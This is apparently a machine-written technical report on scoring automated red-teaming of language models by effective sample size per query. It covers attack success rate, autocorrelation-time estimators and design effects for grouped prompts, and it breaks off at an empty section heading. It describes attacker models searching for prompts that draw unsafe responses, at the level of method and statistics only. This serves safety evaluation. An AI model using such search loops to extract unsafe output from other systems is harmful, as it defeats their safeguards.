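# Effective sample size per query as a measure of automated red-teaming efficiency

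## Automated red-teaming as a sequence of queries

Red-teaming a language model means searching for inputs that make it produce unsafe outputs, so that its developer learns of the failures before users encounter them. People first did this by hand. In automated red-teaming, software does the search and can send a model hundreds of thousands of prompts. Each run is a long sequence of queries that are often very similar. Effective sample size (ESS) per query is a proposed score for such runs. It is the number of independent attempts that the sequence is equivalent to, divided by the number of queries in the sequence.

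### The loop and its vocabulary

Most automated methods repeatedly propose a prompt, query the model under test, judge the response, and choose the next prompt. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version built at DeepMind. One language model wrote half a million conversation-opening questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier trained to detect offensive text labeled the answers. The chatbot gave 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7% of the total. Google now uses this approach on its own products. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes automated red-teaming with prompted Gemini models as attackers and a mixture of prompted and fine-tuned Gemini models as judges. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automation makes the boundary between red-teaming and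 safety benchmarking less clear.

Papers name the parts of the loop differently, and several use "query" to mean the harmful request itself. In this report, the *target model* is the model under test, and a *query*, or target call, is one response that it generates, whether or not anyone uses it. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also counts queries this way, including refusals and each response in a batch. An *attempt* is one prompt sent to the target together with its response. The *judge* is the classifier, model or person that decides whether a response is unsafe, and a *hit* is an attempt whose response the judge labels unsafe. An *attacker model* is a language model that writes or rewrites the prompts. Some methods use fixed templates or random variation instead.

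The usual score is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a method gets a hit. ASR@B is that share when the method may make at most B queries per request. It is the average over all requests of sᵢ(B), which is 1 if any of the first B queries on request i produces a hit and 0 otherwise. ASR depends heavily on the budget B. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B on 313 undisguised harmful requests. With one response per request, generated without randomness, 1.6% of requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, 74.0% produced at least one. ASR also depends on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean ASR for one type of attack of 96.0% when judged by keyword match and 2.7% when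 judged by a language model.

Some papers use ASR for a different quantity. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025), for example, averages over attempts instead of requests. *Hit rate* is a better name for this average, which can differ greatly from ASR. A method that makes 100 queries for every request and gets exactly one hit per request has an ASR@100 of 100% and a hit rate of 1%.

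### What "efficient" can mean

An efficient method gets more of something per query, and the literature has at least three different things in mind.

One goal is **finding a first failure**. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) treats red-teaming as waiting for the first successful attack within a budget, and applies survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times. He et al. report the average number of queries up to the first hit, counting the whole budget when there is no hit. If attempts are independent and each has probability h of being a hit, the chance of at least one hit in B attempts is 1 − (1 − h)ᴮ and the average wait is 1/h queries. At h = 2%, the chance of a hit within 100 queries is 87% and the average wait is 50 queries.

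This formula is a harder baseline to beat than it looks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes early experiments at Google DeepMind in which an attacker model had ten turns against a target and could see which of its earlier attempts had worked. The attacker did no better than ten independent repetitions of its first turn would have done, so seeing those results saved no queries.

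A second aim is **estimating how often failures occur**. Efficiency then means a small error for the number of queries used. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a given request draws a harmful response by sampling from a deliberately unsafe variant of the target and reweighting each response to correct for the change of model. They match brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 responses from the target itself would usually include no harmful ones.

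Most automated red-teaming methods show where and how a model fails, but not how probable the failure was before the search began. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that this is because the methods move toward prompts that cause failures. Their own method, RareTrap, fixes a distribution over prompts first and measures the failure probability under it. They tested it on extremely long or repetitive responses, which are more costly than dangerous. Changing the prompt distribution changed the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, so a failure frequency is always relative to a stated distribution of prompts.

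The remaining aim is **collecting failures that represent all the ways a model fails**. An early paper, *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023), sought as many diverse failures as possible within 20,000 queries. *Active Attacks* (2025) argues that an attacker model should be trained to sample harmful prompts across many different modes, rather than only to maximize its reward. On a larger scale, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used automated techniques to elicit more than 1,300 behavioral patterns.

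Diverse failures need not be representative ones. A collection with one specimen each of fifty odd failures is diverse, and gives no hint if nine in ten of the model's actual failures are of a single type. What a representative collection should look like has an exact definition, the *failure distribution*:

p(y | S) = p(y) · 1[y ∈ S] / p(S)

Here y is one possible outcome, such as a response to a fixed prompt or a prompt and response together. Its probability in ordinary use of the model, under whatever distribution of prompts the tester has chosen, is p(y). S is the set of outcomes that count as failures, and p(S) is their total probability. The term 1[y ∈ S] equals 1 if y is in S and 0 otherwise. The formula sets the probability of every harmless outcome to zero and scales up the probabilities of the failures by the same factor so that they sum to one, which preserves their relative proportions.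 If failures make up 1% of all outcomes and one failure makes up 0.2%, that failure gets a probability of 20%.

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) use this definition to measure separately two quantities that a hit count conflates. The first is the compute needed per hit, which equals the compute per sample divided by the hit rate. The second is how closely the hits match the failure distribution. Their benchmark includes a sampler that returns the same stored hit every time, which has a perfect hit rate but gets the worst possible coverage score on all 21 tasks. Sampling the model normally and keeping only the failures matches the failure distribution exactly, but each hit takes 1/p(S) samples on average, or 100,000 when failures occur once in 100,000 responses. None of the methods they tried both used little compute and matched the failure distribution well.

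ESS is most useful for the second and third of these aims, estimating a frequency and collecting a representative set, because both rely on averages over many attempts. Someone who needs only one failure can stop at the first, so the number of independent attempts behind it matters little to them.

### Why edited prompts resemble one another

The idea of ESS comes from the study of Markov chains, which are sequences in which the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose a dry day has a 90% chance of being followed by another dry day, and a wet day has a 60% chance of being followed by another wet day. If today is dry, the chance of rain is 10% tomorrow, 15% the day after and 17.5% the day after that. If today is wet, the chances are 60%, 40% and 30%. Both series approach 20%. The chain's *stationary distribution*, which it settles into and then keeps, is therefore 20% wet and 80%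 dry. In the university lecture notes *Random Walks and Markov Chains*, Nikolov proves more generally that, under some conditions, a chain approaches a single distribution that does not depend on where it started.

Wet and dry days come in spells, so each day's record partly repeats the one before. Someone estimating the share of wet days from 300 consecutive days of records therefore learns about as much as someone with records for 100 days picked far apart.

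The same applies to a method that makes each new prompt by editing the last one, with prompts in place of days. Each edit keeps most of the previous prompt, usually including its topic, its framing and many of its words. If the target model answers similar prompts in similar ways, hits and misses will also come in runs. This assumption needs checking for each target, because Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording can shift the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

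A language model that keeps rephrasing its own output can start to repeat itself. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had language models rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, for 50 rounds. When the models always chose their most probable wording, most chains soon got stuck on one sentence or cycled through a few near-copies. One model kept switching between "begin" and "start". Random sampling delayed the repeats and produced many more distinct sentences. The sentences came from books, film scripts and news, so applying the result to red-teaming prompts is an inference, though the mechanism is the same.

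Their work also gives a reason for caution in applying Markov chain statistics, because a chain of rewrites is not guaranteed to converge to a single stationary distribution. A chain that alternates between two sentences never converges, and a chain with several such cycles ends up in one or another depending on where it starts. Many attacker models also reread their whole history before writing each new prompt, so the next prompt depends on more than the last one and the sequence of prompts is not a Markov chain. Their attempts can still be as repetitive as those of a Markov chain.

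### Equal hits, unequal information

Two hypothetical runs each make 1,000 attempts and get 50 hits, a hit rate of 5%. In the first, software draws every prompt independently. In the second, it starts from a single prompt and makes one small edit after another, producing 20 stretches of 50 near-copies. The target treats all prompts in a stretch alike, and separate stretches are independent of each other. All 50 hits in the second run therefore come from one stretch, so the run is equivalent to 20 independent attempts with one hit.

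The edited run therefore gives a less precise estimate of the hit rate. Its standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically falls from the true value, is about 4.9 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the independent run. The ESS is 20 for the edited run and 1,000 for the independent one, so ESS per query is 0.02 and 1, respectively. Most real sequences of edits will fall between these values, because near-copies do not always get the same verdict.

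*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a fault close to the extreme case in its own experiments on best-of-N attacks, which make N draws and keep the first hit. One arm used a single prompt per request, and the target ran with its randomness switched off. The arm's hundred draws were therefore in effect one attempt repeated a hundred times, apart from small irregularities in how the hardware batched the work. The fix was to turn the target's randomness back on and rerun everything.

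Freenor and colleagues deliberately sent each of 384 prompts to the target 50 times to find out how reliably each prompt worked. They accept that repeats leave room for fewer distinct prompts in a fixed budget. Both the ESS and whether a repeat adds information depend on the quantity being averaged, called the *test function*.

An attacker can have a high hit rate even when most of its prompts are alike. When Perez and colleagues trained their attacker model by reinforcement learning, its hit rate rose from 3.7% to over 40%, and 78% of its prompts contained the word "invisible". Each prompt was drawn independently rather than edited from the one before, so the ESS would stay high after correcting for correlation between successive attempts. The sample would describe the attacker's narrow range of prompts very precisely but leave most of the failure distribution unexplored.

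Searches up to December 2026 found no published study that ranks red-teaming methods by ESS per query. Such a ranking would be useful only if it held across target models, and there is reason to doubt that it would. Eshra and colleagues tested ten models on the same distribution of prompts, and the share of prompts that set off runaway responses ranged from 0.4% to 100%. When the target changes, the verdicts on the same prompts change too, so a method that picks each prompt based on the last verdict will produce a different sequence.

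## Integrated autocorrelation time and effective sample size

Statisticians needed ESS for Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a technique for drawing from a distribution too complicated to sample directly. MCMC runs a Markov chain whose stationary distribution is the target distribution, and its successive draws are correlated. The theory of ESS follows from the variance of an average.

### The variance of an average

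Let Yᵢ be the value of the test function on attempt i, and let Ȳ be the average over all n attempts. If the test function is the hit indicator, Yᵢ is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, so Ȳ is the observed hit rate. Assume that the sequence is *stationary*, meaning that its statistical behavior is the same throughout the run. Every Yᵢ then has the same mean and the same variance σ², and the correlation between Yᵢ and Yᵢ₊ₖ depends only on the lag k. This correlation is the autocorrelation ρ(k).

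The variance of a sum equals the sum of the covariances over all pairs of its terms, so

Var(Ȳ) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ)

There are n² pairs. In n of them a value meets itself, which contributes σ². For each lag k from 1 to n − 1, another 2(n − k) pairs lie k places apart, and each contributes σ²ρ(k). Collecting the terms gives

Var(Ȳ) = (σ²/n) · [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρ(k)], with k running from 1 to n − 1

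This is exact. If the correlations die out over a span much shorter than the run, 1 − k/n is close to 1 wherever ρ(k) is large enough to matter. The bracket then approaches the *integrated autocorrelation time*

τ = 1 + 2 [ρ(1) + ρ(2) + ρ(3) + …]

and the variance of the average is about σ²τ/n. An average of m independent draws has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when m = n/τ, so ESS = n/τ.

The derivation assumes stationarity and correlations that decay, but it does not require a Markov chain, so it can apply to attackers that reread their whole history before writing the next prompt.

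When every attempt uses one query, ESS per query is 1/τ. MCMC specialists have long used its reciprocal. *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (Fang, Cao and Skeel, 2017) reports wide support among statisticians and physicists for judging a sampler by τ times the computation per step, which is the computation needed for one independent sample. Geyer (1992), in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, wanted variance on well-chosen examples to be the gold standard for comparing samplers. His reason was that inventing methods is easier than finding out what they are good at, which could also be said of attacks on language models.

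Definitions of τ vary, and a published value gives the correct ESS only with the formula that matches its definition. Many physicists use half the τ above, including Wolff in *Monte Carlo errors with less errors*, who therefore writes the ESS as n/(2τ). *Monte Carlo Methods for the Self-Avoiding Walk* calls the factor of one half purely a convention. It makes τ roughly equal to the decay time of the correlations when they decay exponentially and slowly. Other authors leave out the leading 1 in the definition and write the ESS as n/(1 + τ).

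### A chain with τ = 19

Suppose an attacker edits one prompt repeatedly, and the result of each attempt depends only on the result before it. After a miss, the next attempt is a hit with probability 0.01. After a hit, the next attempt is a miss with probability 0.09. In the long run, moves from miss to hit are as frequent as moves from hit to miss, so the hit rate h satisfies 0.01 × (1 − h) = 0.09 × h, which gives h = 0.1.

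The chance of a hit is 0.91 after a hit and 0.01 after a miss. For a two-state chain the difference between those numbers, 0.9, is the lag-one correlation. Each further step multiplies it by 0.9 again, so ρ(k) = 0.9ᵏ. The correlations at all positive lags add up to 9, and τ = 1 + 2 × 9 = 19. (An author who halves τ would report 9.5, and one who drops the 1 would report 18.)

A run of 1,000 attempts is therefore worth about 53 independent ones. The variance of a single hit indicator is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the naive standard error of the hit rate is √(0.09/1,000) = 0.0095, while the correct one is √(0.09 × 19/1,000) = 0.041. For an observed hit rate of 10%, the naive 95% interval runs from about 8% to 12% and the correct one from about 2% to 18%. The correct interval is wider because hits come in spells that last 11 attempts on average, separated by gaps that average 100. A thousand attempts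 contain only about nine spells of hits, and adding or removing one changes the hit rate by a percentage point.

Keeping only every nineteenth attempt loses information. Attempts 19 places apart still have a correlation of 0.9¹⁹, or 0.14, so the 53 that are kept are equivalent to only about 40 independent attempts. Geyer proves that such thinning always increases the variance for a *reversible* chain, one that looks statistically the same run forwards or backwards, provided that using a draw takes no work once it has been generated. Thinning can help when each retained draw takes a lot of work to process, for example when a person has to judge it.

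### One run, many values of τ

A sampler can have a different autocorrelation time τ for each test function. In the same run of 1,000 attempts, suppose the judge gives each hit a harm score from 1 to 5, with all scores equally likely and independent, and gives each miss a 0. Because scores vary within a spell, each hit adds a little new information, so τ for the average score is about 15 and the ESS about 65. Now suppose the prompts drift between two topics, with a 0.2% chance of switching at each attempt. The topic has a lag-one correlation of 0.996 and a τ of 499, so the run is equivalent to only two or three independent attempts for estimating how much time the attacker spends on each topic. A feature that depends only on the target's random sampling, and is independent from one response to the next, has a τ of 1 and an ESS of 1,000.

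Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, criticize the term "effective sample size" because it suggests that the correlated sample could replace an independent sample of that size, when the two are equivalent only for estimating the average in question. They also find that samplers are often less efficient for extreme quantiles than for the mean or median. A red-teamer with an adequate ESS for the average harm score could therefore have a poor one for the share of responses with the worst score. Anyone publishing an ESS per query needs to state its test function.

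ESS can also exceed n. If a high value tends to precede a low one, some of the autocorrelations are negative, errors partly cancel, and τ can fall below 1. For example, an attacker might abandon its prompt after each success and never get two hits in a row. If its results form a two-state chain with a 10% hit rate, the lag-one correlation is −1/9 and τ is 0.8, so 1,000 attempts estimate the hit rate as precisely as 1,250 independent ones would. This is the lowest τ possible for a two-state chain with that hit rate. Vehtari and colleagues observe ESS above n with the samplers in Stan, a widely used statistics package, but they add that a sampler is unlikely to have this advantage for both the mean and the variance. Their software caps the estimate at n·log₁₀(n) because very short runs can produce strange values by chance.

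### Estimating τ from a run

In a real run ρ(k) is unknown, so the tester has to estimate it from the same attempts. To estimate the covariance at lag k, the tester usually multiplies each value's deviation from Ȳ by the deviation k places later, sums the products and divides by n. Dividing the result by the estimated covariance at lag 0 gives the sample autocorrelation.

Putting all n − 1 sample autocorrelations into the formula for τ gives exactly zero for any data. This is because the full sum is proportional to the square of the summed deviations from Ȳ, and deviations from an average add up to zero. Using the true mean, if the tester knew it, would avoid this problem, but the estimate would still be noisy. As Geyer explains, the noise in a sample autocovariance does not shrink as the lag grows, although the true value does. Each long lag adds noise with a variance of order 1/n, and there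 are about n of them, so the total error does not shrink as the run gets longer. Every workable estimator therefore has to cut off or damp the long lags.

**Sokal's window.** The best-known cutoff comes from *The pivot algorithm* (Madras and Sokal, 1988). The tester sums autocorrelations only up to a lag M, chosen as the smallest M that is at least c times the estimate of τ from lags up to M, in the halved convention. A larger c captures more of the real correlation but also lets in more noise. *Dynamic critical behavior of the Swendsen--Wang Algorithm for the three-dimensional Ising model* gives about 6 to 8 as a reasonable range for c if the correlations decay roughly exponentially. For the two-state chain, c = 5 gives M = 48, at which 0.9ᵏ has fallen to 0.006.

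The rule fails when correlations have a long, thin tail. *Critical Exponents, Hyperscaling and Universal Amplitude Ratios* describes simulations of self-avoiding walks, paths on a grid that never cross themselves. The correlations in these simulations fell off only as 1/k over a wide range of lags. Even with c at 20 to 30, the standard window gave values of τ two to three times smaller than a corrected estimate. An attacker that mixes small edits with rare changes of topic could plausibly have a similar tail. Wolff recommends plotting the estimate against the window length and checking by eye that it levels off.

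**Geyer's initial sequences.** Geyer's method sets the cutoff from the data. For a reversible chain, he proves that the sums of adjacent pairs of autocovariances (lags 0 and 1, lags 2 and 3, and so on) are positive, decreasing and convex. A negative pair sum in the sample must therefore be noise, so the method stops adding just before the first one. A refined version also lowers any pair sum that exceeds the one before it to match. In the two-state chain, the pair sums in units of σ² start at 1.9, 1.54 and 1.25, each 0.81 times the last. They total 10, and τ is twice that total minus 1, which again gives 19.

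Every stationary two-state chain is reversible, but an attacker that escalates step by step is not, because its transcript looks quite different when read backwards. Geyer's guarantee therefore does not cover such an attacker. Vehtari and colleagues still apply Geyer's rule to series that lack the Markov property and find that it works well in practice, though their series came from MCMC samplers. The rule can also fail on very short runs, and the documentation of an R implementation, on Quantargo, warns that the estimated variance is occasionally negative when the chain is far too short.

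The batch means method is a simpler way to estimate τ, without computing autocorrelations. The tester cuts the run into equal batches, averages each one, and computes the variance of those averages. Multiplying this variance by the batch length and dividing by σ² gives an estimate of τ. The batches must be much longer than τ to be nearly independent, and there must be enough of them to estimate a variance. Both conditions are hard to meet in a short run. Cutting 1,000 attempts of the two-state chain into 10 batches of 100 gives an estimate of about 17 on average, while 25 batches of 40 give about 14.

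Wolff shows that windows do better than batches on long runs because the bias from a window shrinks exponentially as the window grows, while the bias from batches shrinks only in inverse proportion to batch length. Geyer would reserve batch means for quick checks where experience has shown them to be safe, which excludes most red-teaming because nobody has built up that experience.

All of these estimates can be wrong if the run stays in one region the whole time. Vehtari and colleagues therefore run at least four chains from varied starting points, split each in half, and compare the variation within chains to the variation between them. If the chains disagree, the formula treats the draws within each chain as more strongly correlated, which lowers the ESS. When chains are stuck in separate regions, the ESS is close to the number of regions found. An older package added up the ESS of the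 separate chains, which greatly overstates the ESS when chains are stuck this way.

Their method also replaces each value with its rank among all the draws and converts the ranks to a normal scale, so that a few extreme values cannot dominate. This makes no difference for a hit indicator, because it still has two distinct values afterward and correlations do not depend on scale. The transformation could matter for response length or an unbounded harm score.

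Geyer and Vehtari's group disagree about how to divide a fixed amount of computation among runs. Geyer argues for one long run. He says that disagreement among short runs proves they are too short, but that they can all miss the same narrow peak, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are long enough. A note added in proof to his paper shows that a long run can also fail to reveal a problem. He had entered the wrong formula in one example, so the chain had no stationary distribution, and a run of a million steps showed no sign of this.

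Several chains seem the better default for red-teaming, since attackers easily get stuck on one idea and a single run cannot show that. The chains should be repeated runs on the same harmful request, because the formula would treat differences in difficulty between requests as slow mixing.

### How far off the estimate can be

An estimate of τ has an error of its own, which papers seldom report. For a window of M lags and a run of n attempts, Madras and Sokal's approximation is

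relative variance of the estimated τ ≈ 2(2M + 1)/n

With M = 48 and n = 1,000, this equals 0.194, and the relative standard error is its square root, 44%. If the true ESS is 53, the estimate of τ would typically fall between about 11 and 27, and the estimate of the ESS between about 37 and 94. If two methods each had an error of this size, their estimated scores would have to differ by a factor of three or four before the difference could be clearly distinguished from noise.

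Fang and colleagues give a different formula, which puts the relative error at about √(M/n), or 22% here. We can check which formula is right using independent attempts, whose true autocorrelations are all zero and whose sample autocorrelations each have a variance of about 1/n. The estimate of τ adds M sample autocorrelations and doubles the sum, so its variance is about 4M/n and its standard error is about 2√(M/n). This agrees with Madras and Sokal and is twice the figure from Fang and colleagues.

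The 44% figure is only a guide. *Dynamic Critical Behavior of the Chayes-Machta Algorithm for the Random-Cluster Model (2011)* states that the formula requires τ to be much smaller than M, and M much smaller than n. The values here, 9.5 (halved τ), 48 and 1,000, satisfy this only loosely. An early version of Wolff's formula, which allows for the fact that σ² is also an estimate, gives about 39%. A better estimator would still leave a large error. Even a tester who knew that the sequence was a two-state chain, and had to estimate only its two transition probabilities, would be off by about 30%, because the run contains only about nine moves in each direction.

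The error in the estimate of τ falls slowly as the run gets longer. With M at 2.5 times τ, as here, the relative variance is about 10τ/n. A run of 100τ therefore gives an error of 32%, and reducing the error to 10% takes a run of 1,000τ, or about 19,000 attempts for the two-state chain. Software often accepts shorter runs. Fang and colleagues describe a small program called acor that accepts any run longer than 100τ and uses a window of 10τ. With that window and a run of 100τ, the error is 63% by Madras and Sokal's formula.

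Confidence intervals from runs that are too short also miss the true mean more often than they should. Geyer simulated a process with a lag-one correlation of 0.98, for which τ is 99, in runs of 10,000 steps. He tried six estimators, three of his own and three versions of batch means. With these, 95% confidence intervals contained the true mean in only 87.5% to 91% of 200 simulations. The runs were about 100τ long, and most red-teaming runs are likely to be far shorter relative to τ.

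Vehtari and colleagues instead recommend a minimum total ESS of 400 before trusting the variances and autocorrelations used in the estimate. They chose this number from experience and simulation. The two-state chain would need 7,600 attempts to reach it.

### Runs of 20 or 100 queries

A red-teaming budget of 20 or 100 queries per request is far below these lengths. The table gives exact values for the two-state chain, using the full variance formula because n/τ is too crude when the run is not much longer than τ. The last column assumes that the first attempt is a miss, as when the attacker starts with a plain request that the target refuses.

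| Attempts in the run | Equivalent independent attempts | Chance of no hit at all | Expected hit rate after starting with a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 74% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 5.8 | 33% | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 53 | under 0.01% | 9.9% |

Three quarters of the 20-query runs contain no hit. Their variance is zero, so the sample autocorrelation is zero divided by zero, and software may return either an error or a misleading ESS of 20. A window of 48 lags would not fit inside a 20-query run. It does fit into 100 attempts, but it takes up about half of them, and the error formula gives 139%, which means only that the formula no longer applies. Many attacks also stop at the first hit, so their records don't contain the information needed to compute τ for the hit indicator, namely how long a spell of hits would have lasted.

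The last column shows a separate problem, which τ does not measure. When a run starts with a refusal, 20 attempts are too few for the influence of that start to fade, so the observed hit rate is too low on average as well as noisy. MCMC users discard the beginning of a run for this reason. Geyer finds that discarding 1% or 2% is usually enough, but he is writing about long runs. In the two-state chain, the influence of the starting point takes 44 steps to fall to 1%, which is nearly half of a 100-query run.

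A tester cannot estimate ESS from a single capped run, but can repeat the run many times on the same request, with fresh random seeds, and compare the variance of the run averages with the variance of a single attempt. This directly measures how many independent attempts a run of that length is equivalent to, including starting effects, and does not require choosing a window. With 100 repeats, the relative error of the estimated variance would be about 14% if the run averages were normally distributed, but most of them are zero, so the real error is larger. For a 20-query attack, 100 repeats take 2,000 queries per request.

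Pooling runs across many different requests takes fewer resources, and most benchmarks already hold the data. The tester has to assume that τ is similar across requests and separate the similarity of attempts within a run from differences in difficulty between requests, a problem that falls under ESS for grouped data. For ranking methods, a pooled estimate with those assumptions stated is probably the best that existing budgets allow.

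### Looking for the slowest function

A run can be too short even when it looks long enough for the hit indicator. If the attacker has tried only one topic, hits and misses may alternate quickly within that topic and give a small estimate of τ. The hit rate might change completely if the attacker later switches topics, but the record so far would not show this.

Fang and colleagues illustrate this with a chain that explores an L-shaped region, two long, narrow humps of probability that meet at a corner. In their run, the chain stayed in one leg for about 1,000 steps. The ESS for one coordinate was well above 100 just before the chain turned the corner, a value a user might reasonably have accepted, and fell sharply just after. In another example, they fitted a small neural network. Judging by the ESS for one of its predictions, about 100 draws seemed to be enough, but the error of the fit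 did not settle until after 20,000.

Their remedy is to estimate τ for the slowest test function they can find, as well as for the one of interest. They call its value τ_max, the largest τ over all functions of the chain's state. It leads to a simple rule for run length. Take any set of outcomes, for example all attempts on a given topic, and let p be its true probability. The variance of its observed share is about τp(1 − p)/n. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4 and τ is never more than τ_max, this is at most τ_max/(4n). For the share to be within a tolerance *tol* of the truth with about 95% confidence, two standard errors must not exceed *tol*, which gives

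n ≥ τ_max/tol²

For a tolerance of five percentage points, n must be at least 400 τ_max, so the run needs an ESS of 400 even for its slowest function. Vehtari and colleagues set the same minimum, though they derived it differently. If the two-state chain described the whole run, 7,600 attempts would be enough. The drifting topic from earlier, whose τ is 499, raises the requirement to about 200,000.

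Nobody can search through all possible functions, so Fang and colleagues start from a handful and look for the weighted sum of them with the largest τ. Let C₀ be the matrix of covariances among the chosen functions at the same step, and Cₖ the matrix of covariances between their values k steps apart. With K = C₀ + 2(C₁ + C₂ + …), damped at long lags as before, a weighted sum with weights *a* has

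τ = aᵀKa / aᵀC₀a

Finding the weights that maximize this ratio is a standard eigenvalue problem and takes little computation compared with generating the sample. On a test problem with a known τ_max of 20, the estimates converged to the right value and had a fairly small spread once runs exceeded 3,000 steps, or 150τ. In a logistic regression on credit data, one prediction and one weight both had a τ of about 1, as if the draws were independent. But the prediction error kept changing until after 1,000 draws, and only τ_max indicated this.

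Nobody seems to have tried this on red-teaming runs. Natural starting functions would be the hit indicator, the harm score, the prompt's length, indicators for its topic and a few coordinates of a text embedding, which represents the prompt's meaning as a list of numbers. The list should probably stay short, because a search through many noisy candidates will tend to find one that looks slow by chance. Separately, Fang and colleagues caution that their estimate of τ can be too low when the ESS is below about 10.

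They call the method "quasi-reliable" because it can check only whether the run has thoroughly covered the regions it visited. Thorough coverage makes the chain more likely to enter a new region. But if an entire class of failures never appears in a run, no function computed from that run can show that it is missing.

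## Effective sample size for grouped and weighted attempts

The formula n/τ suits sequential attempts whose correlations fade as the attempts get farther apart. Much red-teaming data has a different structure. A benchmark may contain fifty prompts written from one template, all equally similar to one another regardless of the order in which the tester sends them. Or a tester may draw responses from an altered version of the target model and weight them to represent the original. Statisticians use a different formula for effective sample size (ESS) in each case, but ESS is still the variance of a single independent draw divided by the variance of the estimate.

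### Attempts in groups

Suppose a group contains n attempts, each with variance σ², and every pair of them has the same correlation r. The average then has variance

Var(Ȳ) = (σ²/n) · [1 + (n − 1)r]

because each attempt has n − 1 partners and shares a covariance of rσ² with each of them. Dividing σ² by this variance gives

ESS = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 attempts with r = 0.1, the bracket is 10.9 and the ESS is 9.2. As n grows, the ESS approaches 1/r, so attempts from this group can never provide more information than 10 independent ones. The formula n/τ would fail here because the correlation is 0.1 at every lag, so the sum that defines τ does not converge.

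The ceiling exists because the attempts share something, such as the wording of a template. Further attempts average out everything except the shared part, so the tester learns that template's hit rate very precisely but not how typical the template is.

Survey statisticians met the same problem when they interviewed several people per household. They call the factor 1 + (n − 1)r the *design effect*, and usually credit it to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies it to language models that answer one problem many times. The paper also derives how much each further attempt adds to the effective sample size, (1 − r)/[1 + (n − 1)r]². At r = 0.1, the tenth attempt adds as much as 0.25 of an independent attempt, and the hundredth adds less than 0.01.

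For independent groups of m attempts each, the ESS is the total n divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. At r = 0.1, 1,000 attempts split evenly among 10 templates have an ESS of 92, and 1,000 split evenly among 100 templates have an ESS of 526. If the groups differ in size, m becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by n, which can be much larger than the average size. If one of the 10 templates takes 910 of the attempts and the others take 10 each, the ESS drops from 92 to 12. An attacker that keeps returning to the template that last worked could easily produce such a split.

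Restarts also divide attempts into groups, although attempts within a run are not equally correlated. Bay and Yearick note that the formula still holds exactly if r is the average correlation over all pairs. For the two-state chain with τ = 19, that average is 0.53 in a run of 20 attempts and 0.16 in a run of 100. The average keeps falling as the run gets longer, so a chain's effective sample size has no ceiling. A value of r measured on short runs therefore does not apply to long ones.

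### What counts as one trial

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the design effect to safety benchmarks, which usually draw their prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. With families of 25 prompts and r = 0.1, a benchmark's effective sample size is only 29% of its nominal size.

The 0.1 is an illustration, and the real value may be quite different. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. On a subset of 100 requests, they drew 100 responses to each original from Llama-3.1-8B, and 11% of the originals produced at least one harmful response. When they used each request's rewording with the highest estimated risk, 61% did. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the contrast, but a tester still cannot assume a value for r.

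Kaur's example from practice is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test on 328 held-out prompts. The model gave a response judged worse than a standard refusal on four of them. With prompts as the unit, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the rate per response matters more for deployment because users receive responses. Readers cannot calculate that rate because the card does not give the number of harmful responses. The card also omits r, the correlation between responses to the same prompt. If the five responses to a prompt always agreed, the effective sample size would be 328; at r = 0.5 it would be 547. The card does report that about half of the responses to one flagged prompt failed, a far higher share than four flagged prompts in 328 would suggest for the whole test.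 This points to some correlation within prompts.

Kaur warns against substituting an ESS for n in the usual binomial formulas. A group of 100 independent attempts with a 1% hit rate has a 37% chance of producing no hits. If r = 0.1, replacing 100 with the ESS of 9.2 raises that chance to 91%, while a *beta-binomial* model, in which each group has its own hit rate drawn from a Beta distribution, gives 79%. The substitution overcorrects because ESS matches only the variance of an average, not the whole distribution of hit counts. For confidence intervals, Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model or another method that represents the dependence directly.

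Kaur also counts an entire adaptive campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. This is the right unit for measuring whether a campaign finds any failure. It is stricter than necessary for estimating a hit rate, because 100 attempts of the two-state chain are equivalent to 5.8 independent attempts, and Kaur's rule would count them as one.

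Repeated verdicts from a judge also form groups. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven language models judge each of 250 answers ten times under three different prompts. On the balanced part of the benchmark, the correlation between verdicts on the same answer was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The models were checking answers to reasoning questions, and the correlation may be different for safety verdicts. Still, asking the same judge again looks like a poor way to reduce its errors.

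### Requests that differ in difficulty

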